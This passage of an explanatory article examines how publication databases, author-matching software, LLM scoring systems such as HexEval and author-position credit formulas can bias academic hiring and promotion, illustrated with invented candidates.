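# Bias in AI-generated summaries and scores of researchers' records used for academic hiring and promotion

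## What automated research assessment does and who uses it in hiring

Automated research assessment is the use of software to collect a researcher's publications, calculate statistics from them and, in newer systems, score the papers or describe their author. Committees that hire and promote academics have looked at publication and citation counts for decades. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can also read a researcher's papers, score their quality and write reports on them or summaries of the researcher. Any of these counts, scores or written accounts can favour some candidates for reasons that have little to do with their work.

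### One file in six steps

Inês Duarte, an invented candidate, is a sociologist of education applying for a senior lectureship. Her CV lists 22 works: 14 articles in English, five in Portuguese and three book chapters. She published three of the English articles under her earlier surname, Rocha, and later took two years of parental leave. The university uses software to process her application.

1. It collects her publications from a database such as OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, authors and institutions. It finds 16 of the 22 and misses four Portuguese articles and two chapters. Bias enters here if the database covers some languages, fields or kinds of publication worse than others.

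2. It attributes the works to people. The three Rocha papers go to a separate profile, which leaves Duarte with 13. Some systems also decide how much of a six-author paper belongs to her, usually from her place in the list of authors. Mistakes about identity hurt people who have changed their names or share a common one, and rules about credit can hurt people who often appear in the middle of the list.

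3. It computes bibliometric indicators, which are statistics based on publications and citations. The best known is the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Duarte's 13 papers have 41, 30, 22, 15, 12, 10, 10, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 citations. Eight of them have at least eight citations, but there are not nine with at least nine, so her h-index is 8. The Rocha papers have 25, 14 and 11 citations, and with them it would be 10. Even a correct h-index puts some candidates at a disadvantage, because fields cite at different rates and citations take years to build up.

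4. An LLM scores her papers, often from the title and abstract alone. Suppose it gives one of them 3.05 on the scale of the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which experts grade research outputs from 1\* to 4\*. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, warn that such a number is almost useless until someone converts it into a rank among other papers, because LLM scores bunch together and typically run higher than human ones. They also note possible biases for or against certain methods and topics, and against older papers and papers with short abstracts.

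5. An LLM writes an AI summary, a short text about Duarte based on her CV, her publication record or both. Bias can enter through what it leaves out and through its choice of words. It might mention a two-year gap in her output and omit the leave that explains it.

6. The committee reads the file and decides. Members can give a number more weight than it deserves, or forgive a weak number in a candidate they already like.

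By the last step, the committee sees a record of a sociologist with 13 publications and an h-index of 8. Nobody will notice that nine works are missing unless someone checks the record against the CV.

### When a gap between groups is a bias

Suppose the university reviews several years of applications and finds that women had lower h-indexes than men. That is a group difference, a measured gap in scores or selection rates. A system is biased if it systematically treats candidates or their work differently in ways that the quality of the work does not justify. The distinction is important, but people often treat the two as the same thing.

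Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, distinguish bias from disparity. They define a bias as a direct causal effect of one variable on another that people consider unjustified. Data can help to establish the causal effect, but whether it is justified is an ethical question. They define a disparity as any causal effect, direct or indirect, that has a bias somewhere along its path. In their hypothetical example, gender has an unjustified effect on how much a researcher publishes, and publishing more justifiably leads to a better faculty position. There is then no gender bias in who gets the position, but there is a gender disparity, and they regard the outcome as unfair to the people it disadvantages.

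Duarte's case resembles *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US employment case, as Traag and Waltman read it. The company required a high-school diploma that its business needs did not justify, and race affected who had one. Traag and Waltman call this a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity. In the same sense, software that loses papers when an author changes surname has a name-change bias. Wherever women change their names more often than men, that bias will produce a gender disparity in h-indexes, even if the software is never given a candidate's gender. The remedy is to fix how the software matches authors to papers, because improving the committee's attitudes would not restore the missing papers.

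Average scores can differ between groups even when the scorer is fair. If an earlier panel shortlisted women only when their records were stronger than those of the men it shortlisted, an accurate scorer would give the shortlisted women higher marks on average. The bias would be in the shortlisting. A scorer that marked women down could produce equal averages on the same shortlist and look fair. A difference between groups is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether there is bias or where it is, and equal averages don't show that the scorer is fair.

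### HexEval, a design with its workings on view

*HexEval* (Qu and Lin, 2026) describes a system for assessing researchers in enough detail to check these worries against its formulas. Qu and Lin, computer scientists at the University of Science and Technology of China, published the design in August 2026. They list faculty recruitment and promotion among the decisions that such assessment supports, but they don't report any hiring committee that uses the system.

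HexEval produces six scores. It bases three of them (research rigour, methodological innovation and scientific contribution) on a handful of the researcher's papers, after removing the author's identity. The other three require the researcher's identity. "Knowledge translation" draws on software and patents, "research coherence" draws on the sequence of publications over a career, and "academic impact" is the h-index from OpenAlex. By default, HexEval does not add the six scores together. Qu and Lin argue that the scores are not interchangeable and that nobody should average them mechanically, but a university that wanted a single ranking could still do so.

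Anonymising a paper takes more than deleting the author's name. The software first converts each PDF to text, then applies fixed rules to remove names, affiliations, funding and similar details, and finally has an LLM remove what is left. Qu and Lin checked 100 papers with a second LLM, which looked for explicit clues to the author. The leakage rate was 0.53 after conversion, 0.52 after the fixed rules and zero after the LLM pass, meaning that the second LLM found no explicit clues. Qu and Lin accept that a method's name, a dataset or a style of writing may still identify the author. In a small field, a researcher's own dataset is almost as identifying as a name.

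An LLM then scores each anonymised paper on several criteria, and HexEval averages the results across the researcher's papers. Where human scores exist, a statistical method called ridge regression uses them to adjust the LLM's scores to the human scale. Qu and Lin tested this on 100 papers for each of the three qualities, using scores that peer reviewers had given to submissions at machine learning conferences. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of scores rank the papers in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was .467 for rigour, .356 for innovation and .235 for contribution.

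Those figures are modest, and simpler methods ranked the papers better on two of the three qualities. Having the LLM criticise and revise its own answer gave .436 for innovation, and asking it for one overall score gave .291 for contribution. The adjustment did bring the scores closer to the human ones, reducing the average error for contribution from .516 points to .295. Both results are possible because a system that keeps its scores near the average will rarely be far wrong but will do little to separate better papers from worse ones, and a committee choosing between candidates needs that separation.

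The test also covered only papers, all from machine learning. Qu and Lin did not check whether the average score across someone's papers matches what experts think of that person, and their experiments do not compare groups of candidates. The coherence score has a much higher correlation, .743, but its reference came from other LLMs. Two models scored the full careers of computer scientists and a third adjudicated, and Qu and Lin avoid calling the result ground truth.

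Duarte would score poorly on the half of HexEval that uses her identity. The formula for knowledge translation gives 60% of the weight to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and similar public projects, and 40% to patents. She has neither, so she scores 0 out of 100, and she would still score 0 if her research had led a country to rewrite its national curriculum. One of the five components of coherence is "temporal continuity", so her parental leave could count against her. The coherence score also ignores any work without an abstract in the database, which puts people who write book chapters at a disadvantage. Her impact score would be 8 or 10, depending on what happened to the Rocha papers.

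Qu and Lin acknowledge most of this in general terms. They list incomplete public records, mistakes in matching authors, the poor fit of GitHub and patents to some disciplines, uneven coverage in OpenAlex, and the h-index's dependence on career age and citation habits. They advise using HexEval to support high-stakes decisions, not to determine them.

### What universities are known to use

Universities can score candidates by formula without AI. Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology in China recruits academics using a points table, *人才引进评分标准（2025年）* ("Scoring standard for talent recruitment", 2025). A paper in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* earns 10,000 points, and one in the top tier of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal ranking earns 240. Joint first authors divide the points between them, and a candidate listed second to their own supervisor gets half. A first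 degree from a foreign university in the top 50 of the QS world ranking earns 600 points, more than two of those top-tier papers combined, which is hard to justify by the quality of anyone's research.

There is much less evidence on AI in academic hiring, and the best survey is already old. Nature Careers' *Hiring In Science Survey Highlights* (2025) covers responses from June 2024 by 1,134 people who hire scientists, 563 of them in academia. Of the academics, 54% had no plans to use AI in the application process, compared with 14% in industry. About one in four industry recruiters used it to draft interview questions and screen applications, roughly five times the academic rate, which would put academic use near 5%. The respondents were lab leaders, and hiring for one's own laboratory differs from a faculty search.

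Aalto University's *Will algorithms choose your next lab colleague* reports that Jukka Luoma, commenting for a *Nature* feature, suggested that decentralised recruitment, high stakes and privacy concerns might explain the limited adoption of AI in academic hiring. In January 2026, Langfeldt and colleagues still described the use of LLMs to score papers in departmental reviews that feed into appointments and promotions as untested.

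Brazilian researchers have come closer to automating the overall assessment of a researcher, though only in an experiment and for grants rather than hiring. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Experts analyze the risks and benefits of using artificial intelligence* describes how a team at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul analysed the CVs of 133,000 researchers to predict who would receive a national productivity grant. The predictions were 80% accurate for the category aimed at younger researchers, where the numbers of articles and supervised students count heavily, and less accurate for the others. Accuracy here means agreement with past panels, so a prediction that repeats a panel's bias counts as correct.

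Unofficial use may well be more common than official use. EDUCAUSE, a US association for technology in higher education, surveyed university staff about AI in their work, and 56% had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide (AIR, *AI at Work in Higher Education*, 2026). CUPA-HR's *AI Adoption and Attitudes in Higher Ed HR* adds that 94% of respondents had used AI for work in the previous six months, and analyses the answers of 349 human resources staff. None of these figures is specific to hiring. But a committee member who pastes a CV into a chatbot probably leaves no trace in the university's records, and rules against it are hard to enforce. Dickinson College (2026), in the US, now bars external reviewers from using LLMs to summarise or evaluate its faculty's work, but admits that it won't always be able to detect this.

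### What vendors sell

Hirezon (2026), a US company that sells recruitment software to colleges, launched AI Candidate Summary in March. The product extracts the requirements from a job description, reads each applicant's CV and letters, and produces side-by-side summaries that mark every requirement as met or missing. It also suggests interview questions and points out gaps in skills. For Duarte, much would depend on how it handled a requirement such as "sustained record of publication". The company leaves the scoring criteria to the human resources team and the search chair, and says that people make the final decision. It promises that committees will spend 30–40% less time reviewing candidates, but doesn't describe how it measured this. More than 100 US colleges and universities use Hirezon's software, but the company doesn't say how many use this product or name any that do.

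Universities use Symplectic Elements to keep records of their academics' work. It organises this data but does not evaluate the academics. Symplectic's *From CVs to complete profiles* explains that an academic can upload a CV, from which the AI extracts publications, grants and teaching as separate entries. The software checks for duplicates, and a user has to approve each entry before it goes into the profile. However, a University of Oregon administrator says in the same piece that the university uses data entered with the AI tool in all its major faculty reviews. If a user approved an entry that the AI had extracted incorrectly, the error would go into the review.

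Web of Science Research Intelligence, which Clarivate launched worldwide in May 2026, analyses funding, collaboration and research performance, mainly at the level of the institution. Clarivate's *Announcing the global launch of Web of Science Research Intelligence* reports more than 50 early adopters and development partners in over 20 countries. The announcement does not mention hiring, but its list of planned features includes a closer view of impact "at the department and researcher level", which a university could easily use in promotion cases. Elsevier's Interfolio Faculty Search is a hiring product. Elsevier's *Recruiting the right people for your institution* says the product gathers applications and confidential letters, routes them to committee members and records each step, but does not mention AI summaries or scores.

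## Missing papers and confused identities

Most assessment systems take a candidate's publications from a database, and some read the CV instead or as well. Both methods miss papers, which makes the candidate look less productive or less cited than they are.

### What the databases hold

The choice of database can determine how much of a researcher's work an AI summary covers. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that uses an LLM to write researchers' profiles from their publications in PubMed, a biomedical database. It would produce almost no profile for Duarte, who studies schools.

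Among general databases, Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus choose which journals to include. OpenAlex takes in far more, and Google Scholar also picks up theses, posters and syllabuses from the web. *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024) looked for 62,701 open-access journals in three of these databases and found about 10% in Web of Science, 12% in Scopus and 55% in OpenAlex. Web of Science and Scopus favoured journals from Europe, North America and Oceania. OpenAlex was more balanced, but it underrepresented African journals as much as Web of Science did.

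Some of these omissions are deliberate, since a university may want a database that leaves out weak journals. But a database can omit a regional journal for reasons unrelated to the quality of a particular article, and a Portuguese journal may be the right place for a study of Portuguese schools.

Coverage by language is harder to measure. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared nearly six million articles and reviews indexed in both Web of Science and OpenAlex, about 99% of which were in English. The comparison understates OpenAlex's holdings in other languages because it excludes everything that Web of Science lacks. OpenAlex's language labels are also unreliable. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that OpenAlex labels some non-English publications from Indonesia, France and South Korea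 as English.

In *Author profiles in Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions, ORCID, ResearchGate*, Powell (2026) checked the profiles of 45 nursing academics at Auburn University in the US. The academics had 363 verified publications across three databases, Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions. Their Scopus and Dimensions profiles each contained about 88% of these publications, and their Web of Science profiles contained 67%. Only seven of the academics had a Google Scholar profile. Those profiles listed 63% more items on average, but many of the extra items seemed to be abstracts and posters.

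None of these comparisons gives a separate figure for books or chapters, which make up much of the record in many humanities fields. Software and patents are mostly found on GitHub or in patent registers, so a system has to look for them separately, as HexEval does.

### How software decides who wrote a paper

Author disambiguation is the task of working out which papers belong to which person. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, describe a simple version. Their program gathers all the papers under one name, compares them in pairs and makes up to four checks:

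1. Do the two authors share a co-author?
2. Are their affiliations the same or nearly the same?
3. Are the titles, abstracts and keywords very similar?
4. Does one author cite the other's work?

The program assigns two papers to the same person if it finds a single match, and to different people if it finds none. In a set of 65,241 Chinese physics papers, 35,873 names appeared more than once. The program resolved 15,583 of them by shared co-authors, another 6,327 by affiliation, and only 246 by topic and 137 by citations. According to Powell, Scopus uses much the same evidence, plus email addresses.

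Splitting errors divide one person's papers among several profiles, and merging errors (specialists often say "lumping") put several people's papers into one. The four checks make it fairly easy to predict who will be affected. A researcher who moves to a new university, finds new collaborators and changes topic may not match their own earlier papers on any of them. Two people called Wang Wei in one large department will match on affiliation. Stricter rules reduce merging but increase splitting. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, point out that the usual accuracy measures don't explicitly distinguish the two errors, so a candidate can't tell from a good overall score which one to expect.

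Chinese names are especially easy to confuse when romanised. 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei", and about 87% of the population shares 100 surnames. When She and colleagues romanised the names in their physics papers, 81,177 distinct names became 68,601. Their program did about equally well on the original and romanised names, though they tested it on only 80 pairs. The second check often has no institutions to compare, because only 44% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex have a linked institution, according to *Beyond openness* (2025).

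Transliteration can also split one person's record across several spellings of their name. *Peculiarities of gender disambiguation and ordering of non-English authors' names* (2022) describes an economics author who appears under six spellings. Two of them look identical on screen, but one contains a Cyrillic letter.

### Measured error rates

The largest recent test, *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026), compared OpenAlex and Dimensions with the records that 30 universities keep in Symplectic Elements, where researchers or their colleagues confirm most of the papers. Porter has an interest in the result, as an employee of Digital Science, which makes Dimensions and owns Symplectic.

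OpenAlex split 35.1% of the researchers across several profiles, and Dimensions split 19.6%. Ignoring profiles with a single paper barely changed these shares (32.8% and 18.7%). Some profiles also appeared to merge different people. In OpenAlex, 137,947 profiles each listed more than 40 institutions, which no real career would produce, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions. Some universities use Dimensions to suggest papers to their staff, so the comparison may favor Dimensions, but this is unlikely to have created split profiles in OpenAlex. A bigger limitation is that 28 of the 30 universities are in mainly English-speaking research systems.

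*OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database of the same name, found the work of the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin split across three profiles. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found 19,030 publications and an h-index of 254 attributed to one "Xiaohong Chen", who is almost certainly several people.

Scopus seems to match papers to researchers more accurately than Web of Science. *Science-wide mapping of institutions based on affiliated authors' impact* (2026) cites a 2020 internal review, which found that on average 98.1% of the papers in a Scopus profile belonged to the right person and that the profile held 94.4% of that person's papers. Powell found only two wrong papers among 318 in the nursing academics' Scopus profiles. In Web of Science, more than half were wrong (271 of 513), mostly because the database had confused people with similar surnames and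 initials in related fields, although this sample came from one small college.

The evidence on East Asian names is mixed. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) examined the crude method of matching on surname and initials. In biology, people with Asian surnames were 17% of authors but 62–69% of those it misidentified. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested Clarivate's more sophisticated identifiers on 900 researchers from each of China, the US and Europe. Clarivate had split the records of 147 Chinese researchers and 104 Americans across multiple identifiers. Forty identifiers in the Chinese sample covered more than one person, compared with five in the American sample and 171 in the European one. Zhao and Chen don't explain the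 European figure, which suggests that Chinese names alone don't account for these errors.

Software can match papers to researchers with similar accuracy across ethnic groups. *Author Disambiguation in PubMed* (2016) tested a system called Author-ity on scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Over 99% of the system's attributions were correct, it found over 99% of the scientists' papers, and its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point across ethnic backgrounds. But these were established biomedical researchers, who are probably among the easiest people to match.

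### When the name changes

A program like the one that She and colleagues built only compares papers under the same name, so it can't link a researcher's earlier papers to those published under a new surname. This could affect many women. WIA Report's *For Academic Women Who Marry, Name Change Can Be Problematic* cites a 2019 survey in which 57% of women with a PhD had changed their name on marriage.

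Hardly anyone has measured how many papers go missing as a result. For *Collaboration enhances career progression in academic science, especially for female researchers*, van der Wal, Thorogood and Horrocks (2021) looked up 123 women who seemed from Scopus to have stopped publishing, and found that only two had carried on under another name. This suggests that whole careers rarely vanish, but the check would not have caught someone like Duarte, who kept publishing and lost three papers.

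Linking a transgender researcher's old name to their new one repairs their publication record but can reveal that they are trans. Gaskins and McClain (2021), in *Visible name changes promote inequity for transgender researchers*, want a central way to change a name, so that researchers don't have to contact every journal they have published in.

Evaluators may not hold a visible change of surname against a candidate. *What Is in a Name?* reports an experiment in which women whose Google Scholar profile showed a surname change received more favourable ratings, contrary to the researchers' prediction. If name changes do harm candidates, papers missing from their records are a more likely cause than evaluators' attitudes.

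### Thirty papers in two profiles

Zhang Min, another invented candidate, is a materials scientist with 30 papers. She worked on solar cells in Wuhan until 2021, then moved to Leeds and began studying batteries with new colleagues. The database puts her 22 Wuhan papers in one profile and her eight Leeds papers in another, and the university's software uses the larger one.

The 22 papers have 60, 45, 38, 30, 26, 22, 19, 17, 15, 13, 12, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 citations. What she loses depends on how often the other eight are cited. They could be well cited, with 52, 34, 28, 21, 18, 16, 6 and 2 citations, or poorly cited, with 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

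| | Profile the software uses | Full record, eight papers well cited | Full record, eight papers little cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Citations | 353 | 530 | 385 |
| h-index | 11 | 15 | 11 |

In the first case she loses a third of her citations and four points of h-index. The second case is probably more common. *Characterization of the Peer Review Network at the Center for Scientific Review* (2014), a study of NIH reviewers, noted that merging split Scopus profiles rarely changed anyone's h-index, because one profile usually held most of the papers, particularly the older ones.

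Even with an unchanged h-index, Zhang could be at a disadvantage if the job is in battery research. An AI summary might say that she has published 22 papers, mainly on solar cells, with nothing since 2021 and no sign of work on batteries. A sympathetic reader might assume that she took a career break. The summary would match her profile, so checking one against the other would reveal no mistake.

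Recent papers seem particularly likely to be missing from a researcher's profile. Porter searched OpenAlex for a year of new papers that Dimensions had added to researchers' reliable profiles. OpenAlex attributed only 79% to the same researcher, and listed most of the rest under a newly created profile.

Merging Zhang's profile with a namesake's would have made her record look stronger until someone noticed the error. Porter warns that software for detecting implausibly prolific authors can also flag a merged profile, so Zhang might have to explain another person's papers.

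### Reading the CV instead

A CV avoids the identity problem, but software still has to read it correctly. In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on 100 real résumés from Alibaba's recruitment system. A commercial parser recovered 75% of the details, such as employers, job titles and dates. The LLM Claude 4 recovered 90% from plain text, and 95% when other software first worked out the order of the text on the page. That step helps because about a fifth of résumés have several columns, which a program can easily read in the wrong order. Claude 4 was very accurate on dates but much worse at copying long descriptions. Newer models may well do better.

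In *JobHop v2*, Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract careers from about 400,000 Flemish résumés. They then corrected or removed jobs that ended before they began, dates in the future and duplicate entries, and rejoined about 19,000 entries that the extraction had split. Similar errors in extracting an academic's CV could create a false gap or add years to a career. They also discarded any résumé with more than 20 jobs as a likely error, a rule that could exclude a senior professor with a long list of visiting posts.

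Both projects used ordinary résumés. A typical résumé in Zhu and colleagues' system is 300–400 tokens (words or pieces of words), well under a page of text, so the projects' error rates may not apply to an academic CV with 200 publications.

### What ORCID and a check by the candidate can fix

ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number and a public record that the researcher controls. Publishers deposit details of their articles in a registry called Crossref. If Zhang gives her ORCID number when she submits a paper, and the publisher includes it in the deposit, software can use the number to attribute the paper to her even if her surname or employer has changed.

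However, *Manuscript submission systems and metadata completeness in Crossref* (2026) found an ORCID number for at least one author on only 40.8% of 11.2 million articles. Most publishers that use Open Journal Systems, free software popular with small journals, had ORCID numbers on fewer than 20% of their articles. ORCID therefore helps least with some of the journals that selective databases leave out.

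An ORCID number doesn't guarantee a complete record. Of Powell's 45 academics, 30 had a number, but only 12 had a record that listed at least 75% of their publications. *HelioIndex* (2025), a directory of solar physicists that relies on ORCID, missed seven of 34 active researchers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center because one had no number and six had not linked all their papers. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) found 164 suspected cases of split identities in the OpenAlex database, some with the wrong ORCID number attached.

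Correcting an ORCID record may not correct a researcher's OpenAlex profile. Porter concludes from OpenAlex's public code that it uses the ORCID numbers attached to individual papers but does not import the lists that researchers keep on ORCID. Zhang could have a perfect ORCID record and still have two OpenAlex profiles until she asked OpenAlex to merge them. Powell's corrections to Scopus and Web of Science took effect within seven days.

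The simplest safeguard is to show candidates their record before anyone scores it. Zhang would spot the missing battery papers at once. Even if she had to enter all eight by hand, she would need about 24 minutes at Porter's estimate of three minutes each. For promotion cases, Porter recommends using only papers that someone has confirmed or, at most, profiles that agree with ORCID.

Duarte's check would fix less. She could reclaim the Rocha papers and add her six missing works by hand. But a database that doesn't hold those six has no citation counts for them, so they could not raise her h-index no matter how often others had cited them.

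## How credit is assigned by author position

Once a database has matched a paper to a candidate, an assessment system has to determine how much credit the candidate gets for it. The system rarely has a record of what each author did, so it often relies on author position, a person's place in the author list. Position is a useful clue to contribution only in some fields.

### What the order of names means

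In the life sciences, the first author usually did most of the work, the last author usually heads the research group, and the people in between helped. Researchers tend to move from first author to last over a career, as they stop running experiments and start supervising them. Mathematicians and many economists list their names alphabetically, so readers can't infer who contributed what from the order.

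Alphabetical order is tricky to count because it also arises by accident. Two authors who order their names by contribution will end up in alphabetical order about half the time. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, corrects for this. A group of n authors falls into alphabetical order by chance with probability 1/n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For papers with the same number of authors, the share that chose alphabetical order is roughly

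(observed share − 1/n!) ÷ (1 − 1/n!).

If 80 of 100 two-author papers list their authors alphabetically, the estimated share of the 100 that do so intentionally is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 60%. Half of the other 40 are alphabetical by chance.

By this method, authors deliberately used alphabetical order in 73.3% of multi-author papers in mathematics between 2007 and 2011, 58.0% in economics and 56.7% in particle physics. Neither convention is a safe assumption in philosophy (38.8%) or political science (36.3%). Across all fields, the share was 3.7% in 2011, down from 8.9% in 1981. A developer who tested a position-based rule on a random sample of papers from all fields would therefore find few mistakes, even if the rule assigned credit wrongly for most mathematicians.

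The convention has weakened since then, but not evenly. *Order and disorder*, an analysis of the Dimensions database, shows that it has declined since 2010 in economics, education, philosophy and mathematics. *Alphabetized co-authorship in economics reconsidered* (Wohlrabe and Bornmann, 2022) found that about 70% of multi-author economics papers from 1990 to 2013 listed authors alphabetically, including those where the order was alphabetical by chance. In the five most prestigious journals the figure was 83–96%, so position is least informative in the papers that probably matter most to an economist's career.

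Computer science uses both conventions. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) compared the number of alphabetical author lists in each journal or conference with the number expected by chance, and concluded that 630 of 5,622 venues (11.2%) use alphabetical order. An assessment system could run the same test before deciding whether to infer anything from a candidate's position in an author list.

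Particle physics papers also have very long author lists. They averaged 18.8 authors in Waltman's data, and some collaborations have hundreds of members. *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019) found that 75% of papers by large consortia were at least partly alphabetical. A partly alphabetical list may name a few main contributors first and then everyone else alphabetically. A formula that gives less credit to each successive name would credit the first few people correctly but wrongly rank the rest by surname.

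### Formulas for dividing a paper

*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) identified 32 ways of counting, 21 of which divide one credit unequally according to rank. For a paper with n authors, the main options are:

- **Full counting** gives every author 1. Ordinary publication counts and the h-index work this way, so a five-author paper creates five credits.
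- **Fractional counting** gives every author 1/n.
- **Harmonic counting** gives the author in position i a credit of (1/i) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The second author gets half as much as the first, and the third gets a third as much.
- **First-and-last schemes** reserve large shares for the first and last authors and divide the remainder among the others.

With five authors, the harmonic divisor is 1 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 2.283, so the first author gets 1 ÷ 2.283, or 0.438, of the credit. The bottom row of the table uses invented weights, 40% for the first author and 30% for the last.

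| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| First-and-last | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) describes two cruder rules. One gives all the credit for a paper to the first author, and the other gives it all to the corresponding author (the one who deals with the journal).

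The choice of rule can greatly affect how much credit a middle author gets. Suppose Duarte, the sociologist, is fourth of six authors. She gets 1 under full counting, 0.167 under fractional counting and 0.102 under harmonic counting. *The α-Index* (2026) also describes a first-and-last scheme that would give her 0.025.

The α-index itself cuts the last author's share as the number of middle authors grows. On the same six-author paper, that share drops from 0.230 to 0.058, less than the 0.068 each middle author gets. This might discourage senior academics from padding author lists, but it would also penalise the head of a laboratory whose project needed six people.

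### Two candidates under four rules

Paul Adeyemi and Rosa Zamora are fictional neuroscientists who have applied for the same post. Each of their papers has five authors. Adeyemi is first author on six papers. Zamora runs a research group and is last author on ten.

| Rule | Adeyemi | Zamora |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 10 |
| Fractional | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Harmonic | 2.63 | 0.88 |
| First-and-last | 2.40 | 3.00 |

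Zamora is ahead under three of the rules, but harmonic counting gives Adeyemi three times her credit because it gives her the smallest share of the credit for every paper she supervised. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) warns that position-based schemes will often give group leaders the wrong weight. Team size can also reverse the order. If Adeyemi's six papers had two authors each, fractional counting would give him 3.00 and put him ahead.

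Now suppose that Adeyemi and Zamora are economists whose co-authors always use alphabetical order. They could be listed in the same positions as before, and harmonic counting would still give Adeyemi three times as much credit, but only because of his surname. Fractional counting is safer here because it ignores the order, although it gives someone who did nearly all the work the same share as someone who did very little.

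Joint first authors cause a similar problem. Suppose a footnote to one of Adeyemi's neuroscience papers marks him and the second author as equal contributors. *Axiomatic Quantification of Co-authors' Relative Contributions* (2010) notes that harmonic counting allows tied ranks, so each could get the average of the first two shares, 0.33. Software that misses the footnote will give Adeyemi 0.44 and the second author 0.22. If research groups tended to list the man first when a man and a woman contributed equally, this mistake would produce a gender disparity.

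### The indicator behind the "top 2%" lists

The best-known ranking that uses author position comes from Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2016), in *Multiple Citation Indicators and Their Composite across Scientific Disciplines*. Their composite indicator combines six measures:

1. total citations
2. the h-index
3. a version of the h-index that adjusts for the number of co-authors
4. citations to papers the person wrote alone
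5. citations to papers they wrote alone or as first author
6. citations to papers they wrote alone, as first author or as last author

The calculation takes the logarithm of each measure, rescales it so that the highest-scoring scientist gets 1, and adds the six results with equal weights. Author position affects the score because the last three measures overlap. A citation to a solo paper is included in four citation counts (measures 1, 4, 5 and 6). A citation to a first-author paper is included in three, one to a last-author paper in two, and one to a middle-author paper only in the total.

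The composite score ranks scientists very differently from total citations. Only 322 of the top 1,000 scientists by composite score were also in the top 1,000 by total citations. Of the top 1,000 by total citations, 122 had no citations to papers on which they were the sole, first or last author. Ioannidis and colleagues also checked how many of the 47 Nobel laureates of 2011–2015 were among the top 14,150 scientists on each measure, and found 31 by composite score and 15 by total citations. This is decent evidence that the composite identifies leading scientists, but it is little help in judging how well the composite would assess candidates for a lectureship, because almost none of them will be near the list.

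The authors accept that measures based on first and last position are a problem in subfields that list authors alphabetically. Ranking people within their own subfield, as the "top 2%" lists do, does not solve this. Adeyemi and Zamora would be in the same subfield of economics, and he would still gain from his surname.

The latest list, released in October 2026, includes the top 100,000 scientists by composite score and anyone in the top 2% of their subfield. In the notes to *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"*, Ioannidis (2026) warns that some websites may misleadingly present the list as absolute evidence of excellence, and that people who are not on it may still do good work. The list uses Scopus profiles as of 1 August, so later corrections will not change it. Split profiles are a risk even for top-ranked scientists.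 In the 2016 study, 167 of the 1,000 highest-ranked scientists had papers under more than one Scopus identifier before their records were merged.

Women make up a smaller share of top-cited researchers than of researchers overall. Ioannidis, Boyack and colleagues (2023), in *Gender imbalances among top-cited scientists across scientific disciplines over time*, used software to infer the gender of about nine million authors from their names and countries. After they excluded the 36.1% whose gender was uncertain, men outnumbered women 1.88 to 1 overall and 3.21 to 1 among the top-cited.

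| First publication | Men per woman, all authors | Men per woman, top-cited |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | 3.93 | 6.41 |
| 1992–2001 | 2.06 | 3.48 |
| 2002–2011 | 1.57 | 2.74 |
| After 2011 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

The top-cited group has become more gender-balanced mainly because more women now publish. Based on citations received in 2021, women in every cohort were about 0.6 times as likely as men to be among the top-cited. Based on citations from the whole career, this ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.61 between older and newer cohorts.

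This group difference doesn't show that the indicator is biased. But Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the composite gives a lot of weight to sole, first and last authorship, and that women may more often be listed in supporting positions. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, a study of medical reviews, describes ample evidence that women are under-represented in first, last and sole authorship. If part of that shortfall is unfair, scores that reward those positions will reflect that unfairness.

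### People missing from the author list

A counting rule can credit only the people named on a paper. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, used the payroll records of US universities to look for people who were left off. They identified 128,859 people in 9,778 research teams and matched the teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. They then checked whether each team member was named on each article or patent that the team produced.

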